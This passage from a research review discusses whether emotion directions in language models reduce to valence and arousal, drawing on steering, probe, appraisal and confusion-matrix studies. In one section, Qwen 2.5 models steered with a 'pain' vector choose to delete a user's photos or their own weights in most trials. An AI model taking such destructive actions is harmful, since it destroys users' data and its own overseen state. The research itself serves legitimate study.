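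This calculation is rough because it uses cosines averaged over 23 models and a direction built mostly from anger and disgust, which is not pure valence. Still, it suggests that unpleasantness accounts for most of what pain and fear share, and that a large part of the pain direction is something other than unpleasantness. When the pooled controls are the baseline, pain has almost no overlap with fear, but the pain directions from the two wordings still have a cosine of .80, so the remainder isn't just noise.

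Injury explains only a little of the remainder. The team also wrote sentences that describe an injury but state that the person feels no pain. With the free wording, these scored between −0.4 and +0.3 standard deviations on the pain direction, compared with +0.7 to +0.9 for painful sentences. The injury sentences still scored above every other control, so the direction partly reflects injury too.

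### When fear rises and pain falls

If the pain and fear readings both measured only unpleasantness, they should rise and fall together in new texts. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this with 420 short conversations. In some, the user mistreats the model, for example by insulting it or repeatedly rejecting its work, and in others the user is suffering. The table gives the average readings in standard deviations from the mean of all the conversations.

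| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| harm directed at the model | +.43 | +.16 | +.23 |
| suffering of the user | −.60 | +.38 | +.29 |

In all 25 models, the pain reading was higher for harm to the model than for the user's suffering. Threats to shut the model down scored high on fear (+.70) and much lower on pain (+.23). A single valence axis can't produce this pattern, because fear and pain are both unpleasant, yet going from harm to the model to shutdown threats raises fear and lowers pain.

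However, the size of the gap probably depends on the baseline. The pain direction used here excludes most of what pain shares with fear, and a direction measured against neutral text would probably give higher readings when a user is suffering.

The results give good reason to be cautious about calling this direction "pain". A user's physical pain, such as a kidney stone or a broken arm, had the lowest reading of all 21 categories (−1.43), below casual chat. Gaslighting had the highest (+.85). When the team rewrote insults so that users aimed the same words at themselves, the reading fell in at least 22 of the 25 models. The direction seems to track something like being attacked or found worthless more than hurting. It is therefore a poor measure of pain in the ordinary sense, but it still reflects a consistent difference between unpleasant states.

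### Steering with pain, fear and sadness

The same team also added the pain direction to the models while they continued neutral sentences, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. As the strength increased, the text first described feeling lost or lonely, then feeling worthless and like a failure, and finally became repetitive or nonsensical. The order was the same in all 25 models. The text contained almost no bodily language.

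The behavioural tests used three sizes of Qwen 2.5, which the team first fine-tuned to stop replying that an AI can't feel pain. The model had to press one of two buttons whose effects the prompt described. The table shows how often the 32B model chose the first option on its first press. All the added vectors were scaled to the same length.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
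|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| agree with a false claim, or correct it | 0% | 11% | 15% | 13% | 3% |

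Unpleasantness alone doesn't explain these results. The fear vector was measured from neutral text, so it kept its full unpleasantness, yet it led to destructive choices no more often than random vectors did. The pain vector had lost much of its unpleasantness but led to destructive choices most often. General disruption also seems unlikely to explain pain's effect. When 100 more random vectors were tested on four of the comparisons, at most five matched pain on any one of them, and the 32B model's accuracy on factual questions didn't change.

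Arousal is harder to rule out. Sadness is lower in arousal than fear, so a two-dimensional account could work if unpleasant, low-arousal states make the model destructive. The words the pain vector promotes, including "hollow", "rejected" and "worthless", would fit that account, as would the similarity between pain and sadness. Across ten choices, a scaled-down copy of the pain results matched the sadness results with a typical error of 7.7 percentage points, compared with 33 for fear. The lamp comparisons fit less well, since sadness produced many destructive choices when the alternative was to do nothing but few when it was to turn on a lamp. A decisive test would compare pain and sadness vectors with equal valence and arousal components.

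The choices are also too odd to read as the effect of a mood. On 52% of prompts, the steered model named the harmful button both when asked which was better to press and when asked which was worse, so it apparently tended to pick the harmful option regardless of the question. At half the steering strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first.

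When offered free relief from pain or a switch connected to nothing, the model steered with the pain direction chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering and 81% with a random vector. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a valence direction from short emotional passages and injected it at the middle layer of several open models. The models removed the negative version when they had a tool for doing so, and avoided options that came with it. Tagliabue and colleagues also tried a reset tool, but saw no such behaviour with pain. The two projects differ in other ways, but we would expect this contrast if the pain direction contains little valence and does something else.

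### Dominance without valence

Anger and fear are traditionally separated by dominance. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* is the only study here that regresses valence out of dominance for a full list of emotions, and it uses GloVe word vectors, not a language model. The dominance residuals for these six unpleasant emotions fall in the expected order: annoyance (+.10), anger (+.06), disgust (+.04), embarrassment (−.01), fear (−.04) and nervousness (−.08).

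The residuals for anger and fear are small, closer to zero than those of most of the 27 emotions. The standard deviation across all 27 is about .09, so the gap between anger and fear is roughly one standard deviation. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* gives no error bars for individual emotions. The regressions that produced the emotion directions were also fairly weak, with correlations of .35 for anger, .30 for fear and .20 for nervousness.

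The pattern of the signs is better evidence than the size of the values. If each sign were a coin toss, annoyance, anger and disgust would all be positive and fear and nervousness both negative one time in 32. But annoyance is close to anger and nervousness is close to fear, so the five signs are closer to three independent tosses than five, which raises the probability to about one in eight.

The largest residuals also don't look much like control. Caring has the highest (+.16), followed by approval and gratitude (both +.13), while excitement and disappointment have the lowest (both −.14). It is hard to see why a grateful person should feel more in control than an angry one. The axis itself may be the problem, because it is largely a second scale of good and bad. The words nearest its dominant end include "wonderful", "fantastic" and "exceptional", and those nearest the other end include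 "severe", "epidemic" and "suicidal". Subtracting valence from it may leave the difference between two kinds of praise as much as any sense of power.

Residuals of .04 to .10 are compatible with dominance as the missing dimension but can't establish it. Human ratings are much stronger evidence for dominance. In the 1977 ratings, anger and fear differ by .68 in dominance, and nearly all of that gap remains after regressing on valence, because their valence is so similar. Word vectors can't show whether language models reproduce this gap in their own activations.

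### Who caused it, and was it predictable?

More candidates come from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how people judge a situation, including whether it is pleasant, who caused it (agency), whether they saw it coming, and whether they can control it. Two equally unpleasant events can differ in agency. People tend to feel anger when someone else caused the event and guilt when they caused it themselves.

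Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for these judgements inside ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used descriptions of events that the writers had rated themselves, using 13 emotion labels and scales for pleasantness, agency, predictability and other appraisals. The models had to name the emotion in each description. They agreed with the writer about 40% of the time or somewhat more, compared with about 50% for other people. The team kept the descriptions that a model had labelled correctly.

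They then fitted a linear probe for each appraisal in their smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. The probes worked best from the middle layers onward. To test whether an appraisal affects the answer, the team isolated its direction from the others:

z = v − Pv

Let v be the probe direction for one appraisal, such as other people's agency, and let P be the projection onto the space spanned by the probes for the remaining appraisals. Then z = v − Pv is the part of v perpendicular to all of those probes. The intervention scales z to length 1, multiplies it by a chosen strength, and adds it to the residual stream. Since z is perpendicular to the pleasantness probe, adding it doesn't change that probe's reading at that layer.

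Steering perpendicular to the direction that best predicts pleasantness is a sound way to hold valence constant, even though that direction was the wrong one to delete in the four-emotion example from the section on removal. In that example, a move along (1, 1) changes the unrelated property s and leaves pleasantness z unchanged. The method depends on the probe's accuracy, and a later layer might still compute a different pleasantness from the altered activation.

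At layer 9 of 16, raising other people's agency increased the share of descriptions that the model labelled "anger", and lowering it increased the share labelled "guilt". Tak and colleagues introduce the idea with the example of raising self-agency to turn sadness into guilt, but their main experiment changes other people's agency instead. Raising pleasantness increased joy and pride, as expected. The method produced implausible changes in the early layers and almost none in the late ones, where the appraisal and emotion directions were nearly perpendicular.

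The shift between anger and guilt is good evidence that valence alone doesn't determine the label. It is weaker evidence against valence and arousal together, because the experiment had no arousal probe to hold constant. Guilt is a calmer emotion than anger. In the word-vector coordinates of *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, anger has an arousal of +.26 and remorse −.19. Lowering other people's agency might simply lower the activation's arousal.

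Two further runs make that explanation less likely. When the team lowered pleasantness and other people's agency together, guilt and fear both became more common and anger disappeared in the middle layers. Fear is about as high in arousal as anger, so a general calming effect should have reduced both. When the team made events unpleasant and unpredictable, the model answered "fear" more often relative to "anger". These are the only results here that separate anger from fear by changing named properties of the situation.

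The combined runs are less well controlled than the single ones because the team did not make the pleasantness and agency directions perpendicular when steering with both. All the steering results come from one small model and concern how it labels someone else's feelings. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals might accompany emotions in the model without causing them.

Agency, or who is responsible for an event, differs from dominance, or how much control the person has. In one description in the dataset, a housemate attacks the writer with a knife. The writer's emotion was fear, and they gave the event the highest possible score for other people's agency. The housemate was fully responsible, but the writer had little control. Telling anger from fear probably requires judging both responsibility and control, or both control and predictability.

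Asking models for appraisals gives mixed results. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025), models rated situations in which another person had one of several emotions. The ratings differed between emotions as expected in every model except Llama 3, whose ratings of accountability did not differ significantly, either for the person themselves (F = 1.78) or for someone else (F = 1.14). Accountability is close to agency, which Tak's team could steer in a smaller Llama. These results may not conflict, because a model can hold information that affects its choice of label without using it when asked for a rating.

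More recent models don't seem to have this trouble. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) compared eight models with 72 people on 270 scenarios covering 15 emotions, each rated on 17 appraisals. The models separated emotions more sharply than people did, with ratings that were closer together within each emotion and further apart between emotions. But the prompts named the emotion ("and you felt" plus the emotion word), so a model could base its ratings on general associations with that word rather than on the particular scenario.

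The 17 scales reduced to at most six effective dimensions for both models and people. If appraisals account for the part of emotion vectors that valence and arousal don't, they would therefore add only a few dimensions. The participation ratios of about 7 to 8 in Gemma 2 describe something different from this count. Nobody appears to have fitted appraisal ratings to the 171 emotion vectors and measured how much they explain of the variance that valence and arousal leave.

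### Features for single emotions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers can then look for features that correspond to particular emotions without deciding beforehand which dimensions matter.

Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, searched dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to find features for 27 emotions. Several of these emotions, such as fear, horror and anxiety, are close in valence and arousal. They first selected features that make emotion words more likely in the output. A language model then rated how well each feature's top 25 words fitted the target emotion. Finally, they steered with the feature, and five other language models chose an emotion from a list to describe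 the resulting text.

In Llama, 24 of the 27 emotions each had their own feature, and a 25th had one that partly worked. The other two needed combinations of features. Joy required the feature for excitement and one for a reverent, grateful first-person voice, while adoration required that voice feature, one for romance, and one for showing feelings through description. All 27 emotions were produced in Llama and 23 in Gemma. Gemma tended to evoke emotions through scenes and images, while Llama named them, and this made the judges less likely to agree on Gemma's output.

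The number of features is weak evidence that the models have two dozen emotional dimensions, because a dictionary this large can assign separate features to directions that lie in the same plane. If 27 directions were spread evenly around a circle, neighbours would be about 13 degrees apart, and a model might well produce different words for directions that close. Testing for dimensions beyond valence and arousal would require measuring the angles between the features, or steering with them after removing their valence and arousal components.

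The search also began with emotion words, so it favoured features that control vocabulary. By contrast, Tagliabue and colleagues found no feature that cleanly captured pain in three models, and features labelled "pain and suffering" often responded to something else. Yet a simple difference of averages gave a consistent direction for pain in all 25 models. Finding or not finding a feature with the right label is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has a distinction.

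Other studies using sparse autoencoders give mixed evidence. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) examined features for six basic emotions in seven Gemma and Llama models and found that the relevant information appears in different parts of the network for different emotions. The location would probably vary less if all six emotions were combinations of valence and arousal. However, when Wu and colleagues compressed such features into three dimensions, each dimension correlated with both valence and arousal. The two findings are compatible if the features carry valence and arousal together with something more specific, and compression keeps mainly what the features share.

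## Are emotions confused mainly with neighbours in valence and arousal?

Another way to look for information beyond valence and arousal is to examine a classifier's mistakes. A confusion matrix counts how often a probe or model assigns each label to texts expressing each emotion. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and the other cells show which emotions the classifier confuses. This test has no removal step, so valence left behind by incomplete removal can't distort the results, though other factors can.

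### What two coordinates would predict

Suppose a model represents each text only by its valence and arousal. Texts about one emotion scatter around that emotion's average position, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. If the averages for two emotions are a distance d apart, the best possible classifier tells them apart with accuracy

Φ(d / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two emotions .50 apart can be told apart 90% of the time, the accuracy falls to 74% at a distance of .25, 60% at .10 and 50%, which is guessing, at zero.

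If a model confuses emotions more often when they are close in valence and arousal, that is only weak evidence that its emotion geometry reduces to those two dimensions. A model with ten emotional dimensions would also confuse broadly similar emotions most often. It is much harder to explain with only two dimensions why two emotions with nearly equal valence and arousal are rarely confused.

With enough emotions, a regression can test this:

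cᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁dᵢⱼ + β₂|Dᵢ − Dⱼ| + β₃Fᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is the average of the rate at which emotion i receives label j and the rate at which j receives label i, and dᵢⱼ is their distance in the valence–arousal plane. D is dominance, and Fᵢⱼ is 1 if the two emotions belong to the same family, such as anger and annoyance, and 0 otherwise. Researchers need to choose the families before seeing the errors. If valence and arousal are enough to explain the confusions, β₂ and β₃ should be close to zero.

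The relationship between confusion rate and distance is curved, so ranks or logarithms of the rates may fit better than raw rates. Distances should be measured on the model's own axes as well as from human ratings, because errors in the ratings could cause some of the effect of valence to be attributed to dominance. As with partial correlation, a fair significance test should shuffle emotions rather than pairs.

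### A small confusion matrix by hand

Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026), in *TEMPER*, rewrote maths problems in six emotional tones and asked people and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to name the emotion. Haiku made 50 judgements per emotion. These are its answers for the four unpleasant ones:

| Intended emotion | "anger" | "disgust" | "fear" | "sadness" | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
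| anger | 24 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| disgust | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fear | 0 | 3 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| sadness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Haiku labelled 44% of the angry texts "disgust" and none of the disgusted texts "anger", so the confusion rate for the pair is 22%. The distances below use the word-vector coordinates from *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*.

| Pair | Confusion rate | Distance in the plane |
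|---|---|---|
| anger–fear | 0% | .03 |
| anger–disgust | 22% | .22 |
| fear–disgust | 3% | .25 |
| disgust–sadness | 0% | .25 |
| anger–sadness | 0% | .47 |
| fear–sadness | 0% | .49 |

The average distance is .285 and the average confusion rate is 4.2%. The products of each pair's deviations from these averages sum to −1.54, and the squared deviations in distance sum to .148, so the regression slope is −1.54/.148, or about −10 percentage points per unit of distance. The regression line predicts the most confusion, 7%, for anger and fear, which Haiku never confused. It predicts 5% for anger and disgust, but the actual rate is 22%. The correlation between distance and confusion is only −.20.

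The 1977 human ratings from the first section allow a comparison with dominance for three of the pairs:

| Pair | Confusion rate | Valence and arousal | With dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| anger–disgust | 22% | .26 | .29 |
| fear–disgust | 3% | .25 | .60 |
| anger–fear | 0% | .13 | .69 |

Distance in the valence-arousal plane ranks the three pairs in reverse order, and adding dominance corrects the ranking. But three pairs would fall into the correct order by chance one time in six, and grouping anger and disgust in one emotion family would explain the main error just as well.

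The errors are also lopsided, which no distance can explain, because the distance from anger to disgust is the same in both directions. Haiku simply used the label "disgust" a lot, 75 times for 50 disgusted texts. A standard correction for such preferences, from Luce's choice model in psychology, estimates the similarity of two emotions as

√(nᵢⱼnⱼᵢ / nᵢᵢnⱼⱼ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of texts of emotion i that received label j. After adding a half to every cell to avoid zeros, the similarity is .095 for anger and disgust, .027 for fear and disgust, and .015 for anger and fear. The order stays the same, but much of the 22% seems to reflect Haiku's preference for one label.

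### Which errors are common?

Sorting all the errors from the same experiment, including those with joy, surprise and neutral, separates the contributions of valence and arousal.

| Error | Haiku (350 judgements) | People (122 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| between joy and an unpleasant emotion | 0 | 3 |
| between sadness and a more aroused unpleasant emotion | 0 | 2 |
| among anger, fear and disgust | 25 | 6 |
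| involving neutral or surprise | 10 | 5 |

Haiku never mistook a clearly pleasant emotion for an unpleasant one, or the reverse. In *Deciphering Emotions in Children Storybooks* (2025), however, errors across valence made up 48% to 70% of the mistakes of GPT-4o and Gemini models. But those models were labelling storybook emotions, and the only other error categories were arousal and contextual or cultural errors. That left no obvious category for confusions between emotions with similar valence and arousal, such as fear and anger, which matter most here.

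In some text studies, errors between emotions of similar valence but different arousal are more common. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, to label emotions, and the model's largest error was labelling disgust as "sadness". Anger was not confused mainly with any one emotion.

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, found a similar mix inside Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. They assembled about 400,000 Reddit-style texts in seven classes (six basic emotions and neutral) and trained small neural networks to predict the class from the activation at the last token. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 14% (chance) before the first layer, 64% a quarter of the way through the layers, 72% halfway, 80% at three-quarters and 79% at the last layer. Llama 3.2 3B peaked earlier, at 78% halfway through.

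When Zhang and Zhong plotted the final-layer probes' outputs for four models, joy grouped with surprise, anger with disgust, and fear with sadness in every model. Anger and disgust overlapped almost completely. If distance in the valence-arousal plane determined the groups, fear would group with anger rather than sadness. The grouping fits the word-vector dominance values better, which are higher for anger and disgust than for fear and sadness once valence is removed.

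The plots are only moderate evidence, because they reduce seven probabilities to two dimensions and can make well-separated emotions overlap. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the probes distinguish anger from disgust either. The best probe scored 81%, and a probe that chose randomly between those two emotions but made no other mistakes would score 86%. Traces of a user's anger lasted longer in the models' activations during a reply than traces of disgust, which is some evidence of a difference.

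Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, found nearly the same arrangement when a model was producing emotions instead of recognizing them. They told Llama 3.2 3B to respond to 480 short event descriptions in each of six emotions. By layer 12, anger was near disgust and sadness was near fear, while happiness and surprise were separate. Since the instruction specified the emotion, mislabelled texts can't explain the pattern, although similarity between the instruction words might.

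### Can models separate the close pairs?

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, report how accurately each emotion can be distinguished from all the others. These accuracies limit how often particular pairs can be confused. To find a direction for fear, for example, they paired fearful texts with texts about other emotions, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and took the first principal component of the differences. For each test, they compared a fearful text with a text about another emotion and counted the result as correct if the fearful one lay further along the direction, so guessing would give 50%.

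The directions were fitted on scenarios written by a language model, then tested on people's descriptions of events in their own lives, with the emotion words masked. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fear direction distinguished fear from the other five emotions 96.5% of the time. If those five emotions were equally represented, a fifth of the comparison texts expressed anger. Even if every mistake involved an anger text, the direction would still have separated fear from anger 82.5% of the time (100 − 5 × 3.5). If fear and anger had been indistinguishable, the overall figure couldn't have exceeded 90%.

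In Gemma 2 9B, where accuracy for disgust was 97%, the same calculation gives a separation between disgust and anger of at least 85%. This suggests that the overlap in Zhang and Zhong's plots comes partly from their texts or from the flattening. Both limits are slightly optimistic, because Maheswaran and Desarkar report accuracy at the best layer for each emotion. The separation could still lie within the model's own valence–arousal plane, which may place anger and fear further apart than human ratings do.

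In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber compared errors with ratings more directly. They made a two-dimensional map of the distances between emotions, based on classifier accuracy, and compared it with human ratings of valence and arousal for 17 of the categories. The match was better than chance in 36 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral 7B's 32. So how easily a classifier can separate two emotions depends on their valence and arousal. But the map discards whatever doesn't fit into two dimensions, so the test can't show that only valence and arousal matter.

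### Errors that come from the labels

Some errors come from the labels. Qwen3-32B, another language model, supplied the labels in Zhang and Zhong's dataset, and in one example from the paper it labelled a gushing compliment "sadness". If Qwen labels anger and disgust inconsistently, no probe can reproduce its labels perfectly. In the BERT study, errors were also concentrated where human annotators disagreed.

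People made some of Haiku's mistakes too. They labelled three of 20 angry maths problems "disgust" but never labelled a disgusted one "anger". Dokme and colleagues attribute this to insults such as "pathetic" and "stupid", which can express either emotion. Yet a classifier trained on such rewrites agreed with the intended emotion 99.3% of the time, so the texts contain enough information to separate the two, at least for a classifier that has learned how the rewriting model expresses them.

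Unequal class sizes can create lopsided errors, because a classifier trained on them tends to predict the common labels too often. Zhang and Zhong's natural comments included 40,543 angry ones and only 6,794 fearful ones. They balanced the classes by duplicating examples in the training data and discarding some from the test data, but duplicating fearful comments doesn't make them more varied.

Near-synonyms complicate the analysis of long lists such as the one behind Hollowell's 171-way classifier. "Afraid" and "scared" are close in valence and arousal, but also in every other respect. Many such pairs would produce a strong correlation between valence-arousal distance and confusion even if the model used a dozen dimensions. The regression should exclude these pairs or assign both words in each pair to the same family.

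A wrong answer also doesn't mean the model lacks the right information. Choi and Weber found that when a model's answer for a text differed from the human label, the activations tended to lie between the two emotions, slightly closer to the human label in the early layers and to the model's answer in the late ones.

### Nearly identical directions in a speech model

Average directions can also hide distinctions. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) studied Moshi, an open "full-duplex" speech model, which means it listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli ran recordings of ten speakers through Moshi as if it were speaking the words itself, and measured the direction of each emotion relative to neutral speech.

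The directions for angry, happy and surprised speech nearly coincided, while sad was clearly separate. Kuli compared directions built from one half of the speakers with directions built from the other half. Between halves, angry had a cosine of .65 with itself and .60 with surprised, and happy had .60 with itself and .59 with surprised. Comparing either emotion with surprised instead of with itself therefore lowered the cosine only slightly.

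Steering largely followed this geometry. With the angry direction added, an automatic emotion classifier gave Moshi's speech an average probability of .18 for angry and .33 for happy. With the surprised direction, it gave .14 for surprised and .46 for happy. Yet probes could still tell the emotions apart in the recordings, even for speakers they had not been trained on:

| Contrast | Chance | Layer 8 | Layer 24 |
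|---|---|---|---|
| angry or happy | .50 | .69 | .75 |
| happy or surprised | .50 | .76 | .74 |
| angry or surprised | .50 | .91 | .88 |
| happy or sad | .50 | .89 | .89 |
| angry, happy or surprised | .33 | .66 | .68 |

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Neutral speech is at (0, 0), angry speech averages (2, 1) and happy speech averages (2, −1). The cosine between the directions from neutral to each emotion is (4 − 1)/5 = .6. Only the second coordinate separates angry from happy speech, so the accuracy of telling them apart depends on how much recordings vary along it. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the best possible accuracy is 75%, and with .5 it is 98%. The cosine is .6 in both cases because it depends only on the averages.

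As with pain and fear, the cosine between angry and happy depends on the baseline. It would be −1 if measured from the midpoint between them. Steering with (2, 1) moves the model twice as far along the shared axis as along the one that distinguishes anger, so it can easily fail to produce anger.

Kuli tried to fix this by removing the main direction that the emotion vectors share. Removing half of the angry vector's component along this direction raised the probability of angry from .18 to .29 and lowered that of happy from .33 to .16. Removing all of it lowered the probability of angry to .02, so the shared direction evidently helps make speech sound angry. Surprise got worse in both cases. Part of the problem is Moshi's output, since even a real angry recording kept only 40% of its anger score when re-rendered. Kuli tested one model and used no human listeners.

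The shared direction may well be arousal, which is high in angry, happy and surprised speech and low in sad speech. *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026) also finds that the sound of speech carries arousal more readily than valence. If so, the speech results don't require a third dimension. Moshi could represent both valence and arousal but give arousal much more weight, and the probe could be separating angry from happy by valence. In text models too, a high cosine between two emotion vectors doesn't show that the model can't distinguish the emotions.

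## Are the remaining differences about emotion, or about words and situations?

Emotion vectors could stay distinct after valence and arousal are removed because they also encode the words and situations that tend to accompany each emotion. Stories about grief often mention funerals, and stories about guilt often mention apologies. The grief vector may therefore partly represent funerals. Removing valence and arousal would leave that information in the vector, and a classifier could use it to recognize grief.

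To guard against this, Sofroniew and colleagues forbade the story writer to use the emotion word or any direct synonym. But their sample story for "desperate" is about a man whose wife has left him, who has lost his job and who faces arrest, so it still contains many of the words that usually surround "desperate". Sofroniew and colleagues accept that some confounds from the stories probably remain in the vectors.

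### How far word counts go

Hollowell's bag-of-words baseline, which uses no language model, matched emotions across different story topics about as well as the Gemma 2 vectors did. Out of 171 emotions, it ranked the correct one first 87.7% of the time in one direction and 88.3% in the other, and removing single-word emotion names made no difference. When Hollowell compared each Gemma model with itself across the two halves, the rate was 88% to 92%, less than five points above the baseline.

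Word counts have an advantage over a match between two models because they use the same coordinates on both sides and need no fitted map. Even so, Hollowell concludes that vocabulary is enough to do well on this task, which limits what the matches between models can show. The matches between embedding-table vectors also suggest that vocabulary is enough.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran a similar check with static word vectors such as GloVe, averaging the vectors of all the words in a text regardless of order. The texts were 709 stories about 12 emotions, which a small Qwen model wrote under Anthropic's ban on emotion words. On new topics, the averaged vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of .84 to .88 and identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Directions built only from the vectors of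 the twelve emotion names still reached an AUC of .75 to .80.

Removing emotion words from human writing also makes little difference. When Barenholtz dropped every GoEmotions comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym, the AUC fell by about one point, from around .80. Masking emotion words is therefore a weak safeguard in other studies too, including the one where a fear direction identified fear 96.5% of the time with those words masked.

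The evidence about pain needs the same caution. Averaged word vectors separated painful sentences from the controls with an AUC of .85 to .88, and whether their pain and fear directions overlapped depended on the baseline, much as it did for the language models. The language models separated the painful sentences from the controls better, with AUCs of at least .91. All 25 also separated pain from intense pleasant experiences, where the word vectors' AUCs were only .66 to .71.

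These baselines show that words are enough for much of the decoding, but not that a language model relies on them. They also don't test the exact objection, because neither Hollowell nor Barenholtz first removed valence and arousal from the word-based vectors. Word vectors contain information about both, which probably explains some of their success with 12 emotions. Two coordinates alone seem unlikely to pick the right emotion out of 171 nearly nine times in ten, so the word counts probably contain much of what separates emotions beyond valence and arousal.

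In ordinary text, it is less clear what the vectors respond to. In the earlier replication on Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell searched a large set of documents for the token that most activated each vector. For 51.5% of the emotion vectors, this was a structural token with no conceptual content, compared with 66.0% of random directions. The emotion vectors thus peak on meaningful words more often than random directions do, but not reliably. In one group of ten vectors, eight peaked on the same numeral in a single chat transcript.

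### Keeman's stories without emotion words

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested models on stories that imply an emotion without using emotional vocabulary. One grief story describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a man's photo and a small urn. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 of these vignettes, 12 for each of eight emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each emotion's vignettes are split evenly among three topics, which for grief are bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship.

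Another 96 texts cover the same topics without emotional content. For comparison, Keeman used 80 crowdsourced descriptions that do contain emotion words. The six models were the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each prompt asked the model to name the emotion in a text, and Keeman trained linear probes on the activation just before the answer.

Probes that only had to tell emotional vignettes from neutral texts scored an AUROC (the same measure as the AUC) of 1.000 in all six models, and reached that level within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder without emotion words:

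| Model | With emotion words | Without | Trained with, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 1.000 | .954 | .852 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | .999 | .933 | .809 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.000 | .988 | .927 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 1.000 | .981 | .925 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 1.000 | .989 | .943 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 1.000 | .987 | .921 |

The loss is 5% to 7% in the small model and 1% to 2% in the larger ones. Keeman concludes that models first detect that a text matters emotionally, without needing emotion words, and then identify which emotion it is, which partly relies on them.

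The neutral texts are plainer than the vignettes, so the first probe might have been detecting vivid writing. To check, Keeman wrote 24 vivid passages about things like watchmaking and tidal flats. The probe gave them an average probability of .04 of being emotional, compared with .999 for the vignettes. This rules out vividness alone, but the neutral texts are about people and the new passages are not, so a probe that added together signals for vividness and for being about people could pass both controls.

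Detecting emotional text is a poor test of whether emotions reduce to valence and arousal. Most of the eight emotions, including rage and ecstasy, are high-arousal states, so a model that represented only arousal might detect such text very well.

### Does the result extend to specific emotions?

The eight-way scores may be weaker evidence for specific emotions than they look, because an average can hide poor performance on the pairs that matter. If the AUROC is the usual average of one-against-the-rest scores, then with equal numbers of vignettes per emotion it is also the average over the 28 pairs of emotions. A pair at chance lowers that average by only .5/28, or .018. A probe that couldn't distinguish rage from terror, but separated every other pair perfectly, would score .982, slightly more than the tuned 8B Llama scored. Gemma's score of .989 is compatible with an AUROC as low as .69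 for rage and terror.

A second problem is that a probe could identify an emotion from a vignette's topic. Keeman divided the vignettes into five groups at random and, for each group, trained a probe on the other four and tested it on that group. For most test vignettes, the training set would contain others on the same topic and emotion, so a probe could learn that urns and empty chairs go with grief, and that missing money goes with rage. Training on two topics and testing on the third would have prevented this, but Keeman reports no such split.

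The transfer scores in the last column avoid this problem because the training texts came from other writers. They are the best evidence in the study that the probes detect something more general than Keeman's plots. But they don't establish much about emotions with similar valence and arousal. A probe that could not distinguish rage, terror and loathing from one another, but made no other mistakes, would score .946, higher than any of the transfer scores.

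Keeman also tested whether vignettes about one emotion resemble each other across topics more than they resemble vignettes about other emotions. None of the 48 tests, one for each emotion in each model, was significant after correction. The lowest uncorrected p-values were for grief, at .004 in the base Gemma and .006 in the tuned 8B Llama. Keeman estimates that the tests had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size observed, so the results are weak evidence either way. In four of the six models, activations clustered more by whether the text contained emotion words than by which emotion it conveyed.

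Another experiment used activation patching, which copies the model's activations from one text into its processing of another. When Keeman copied from a text with emotion words into a vignette about the same emotion, patching at the best layers succeeded for seven of eight pairs (87.5%). When the emotions differed, such as rage copied into grief, patching succeeded for all 17 pairs. Keeman infers that the patch signals that the text is emotionally important, and that the model then correctly identifies the vignette's own emotion.

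That conclusion depends on what counts as a successful patch. Keeman defines success as a shift in the model's answer toward the source emotion. By that definition, copying rage into grief moved the answer toward rage, so the patch did transfer the emotion category. The conclusion follows only if success means giving the right answer for the vignette, as Keeman's discussion implies. Until it's clear which meaning applies, the patching result doesn't support either view. The samples, 8 and 17 pairs, are also small.

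A knockout experiment gives some evidence that the small model does more processing when emotion words are missing. Keeman disabled one attention layer at a time in the tuned 1B Llama. Accuracy fell by more than 20% for only one of the 16 layers when emotion words were present, but for 12 when they were missing. The larger models had almost no such layers. The small model may be combining details of the situation, or its answers may have been less certain without emotion words, so that any damage could change them.

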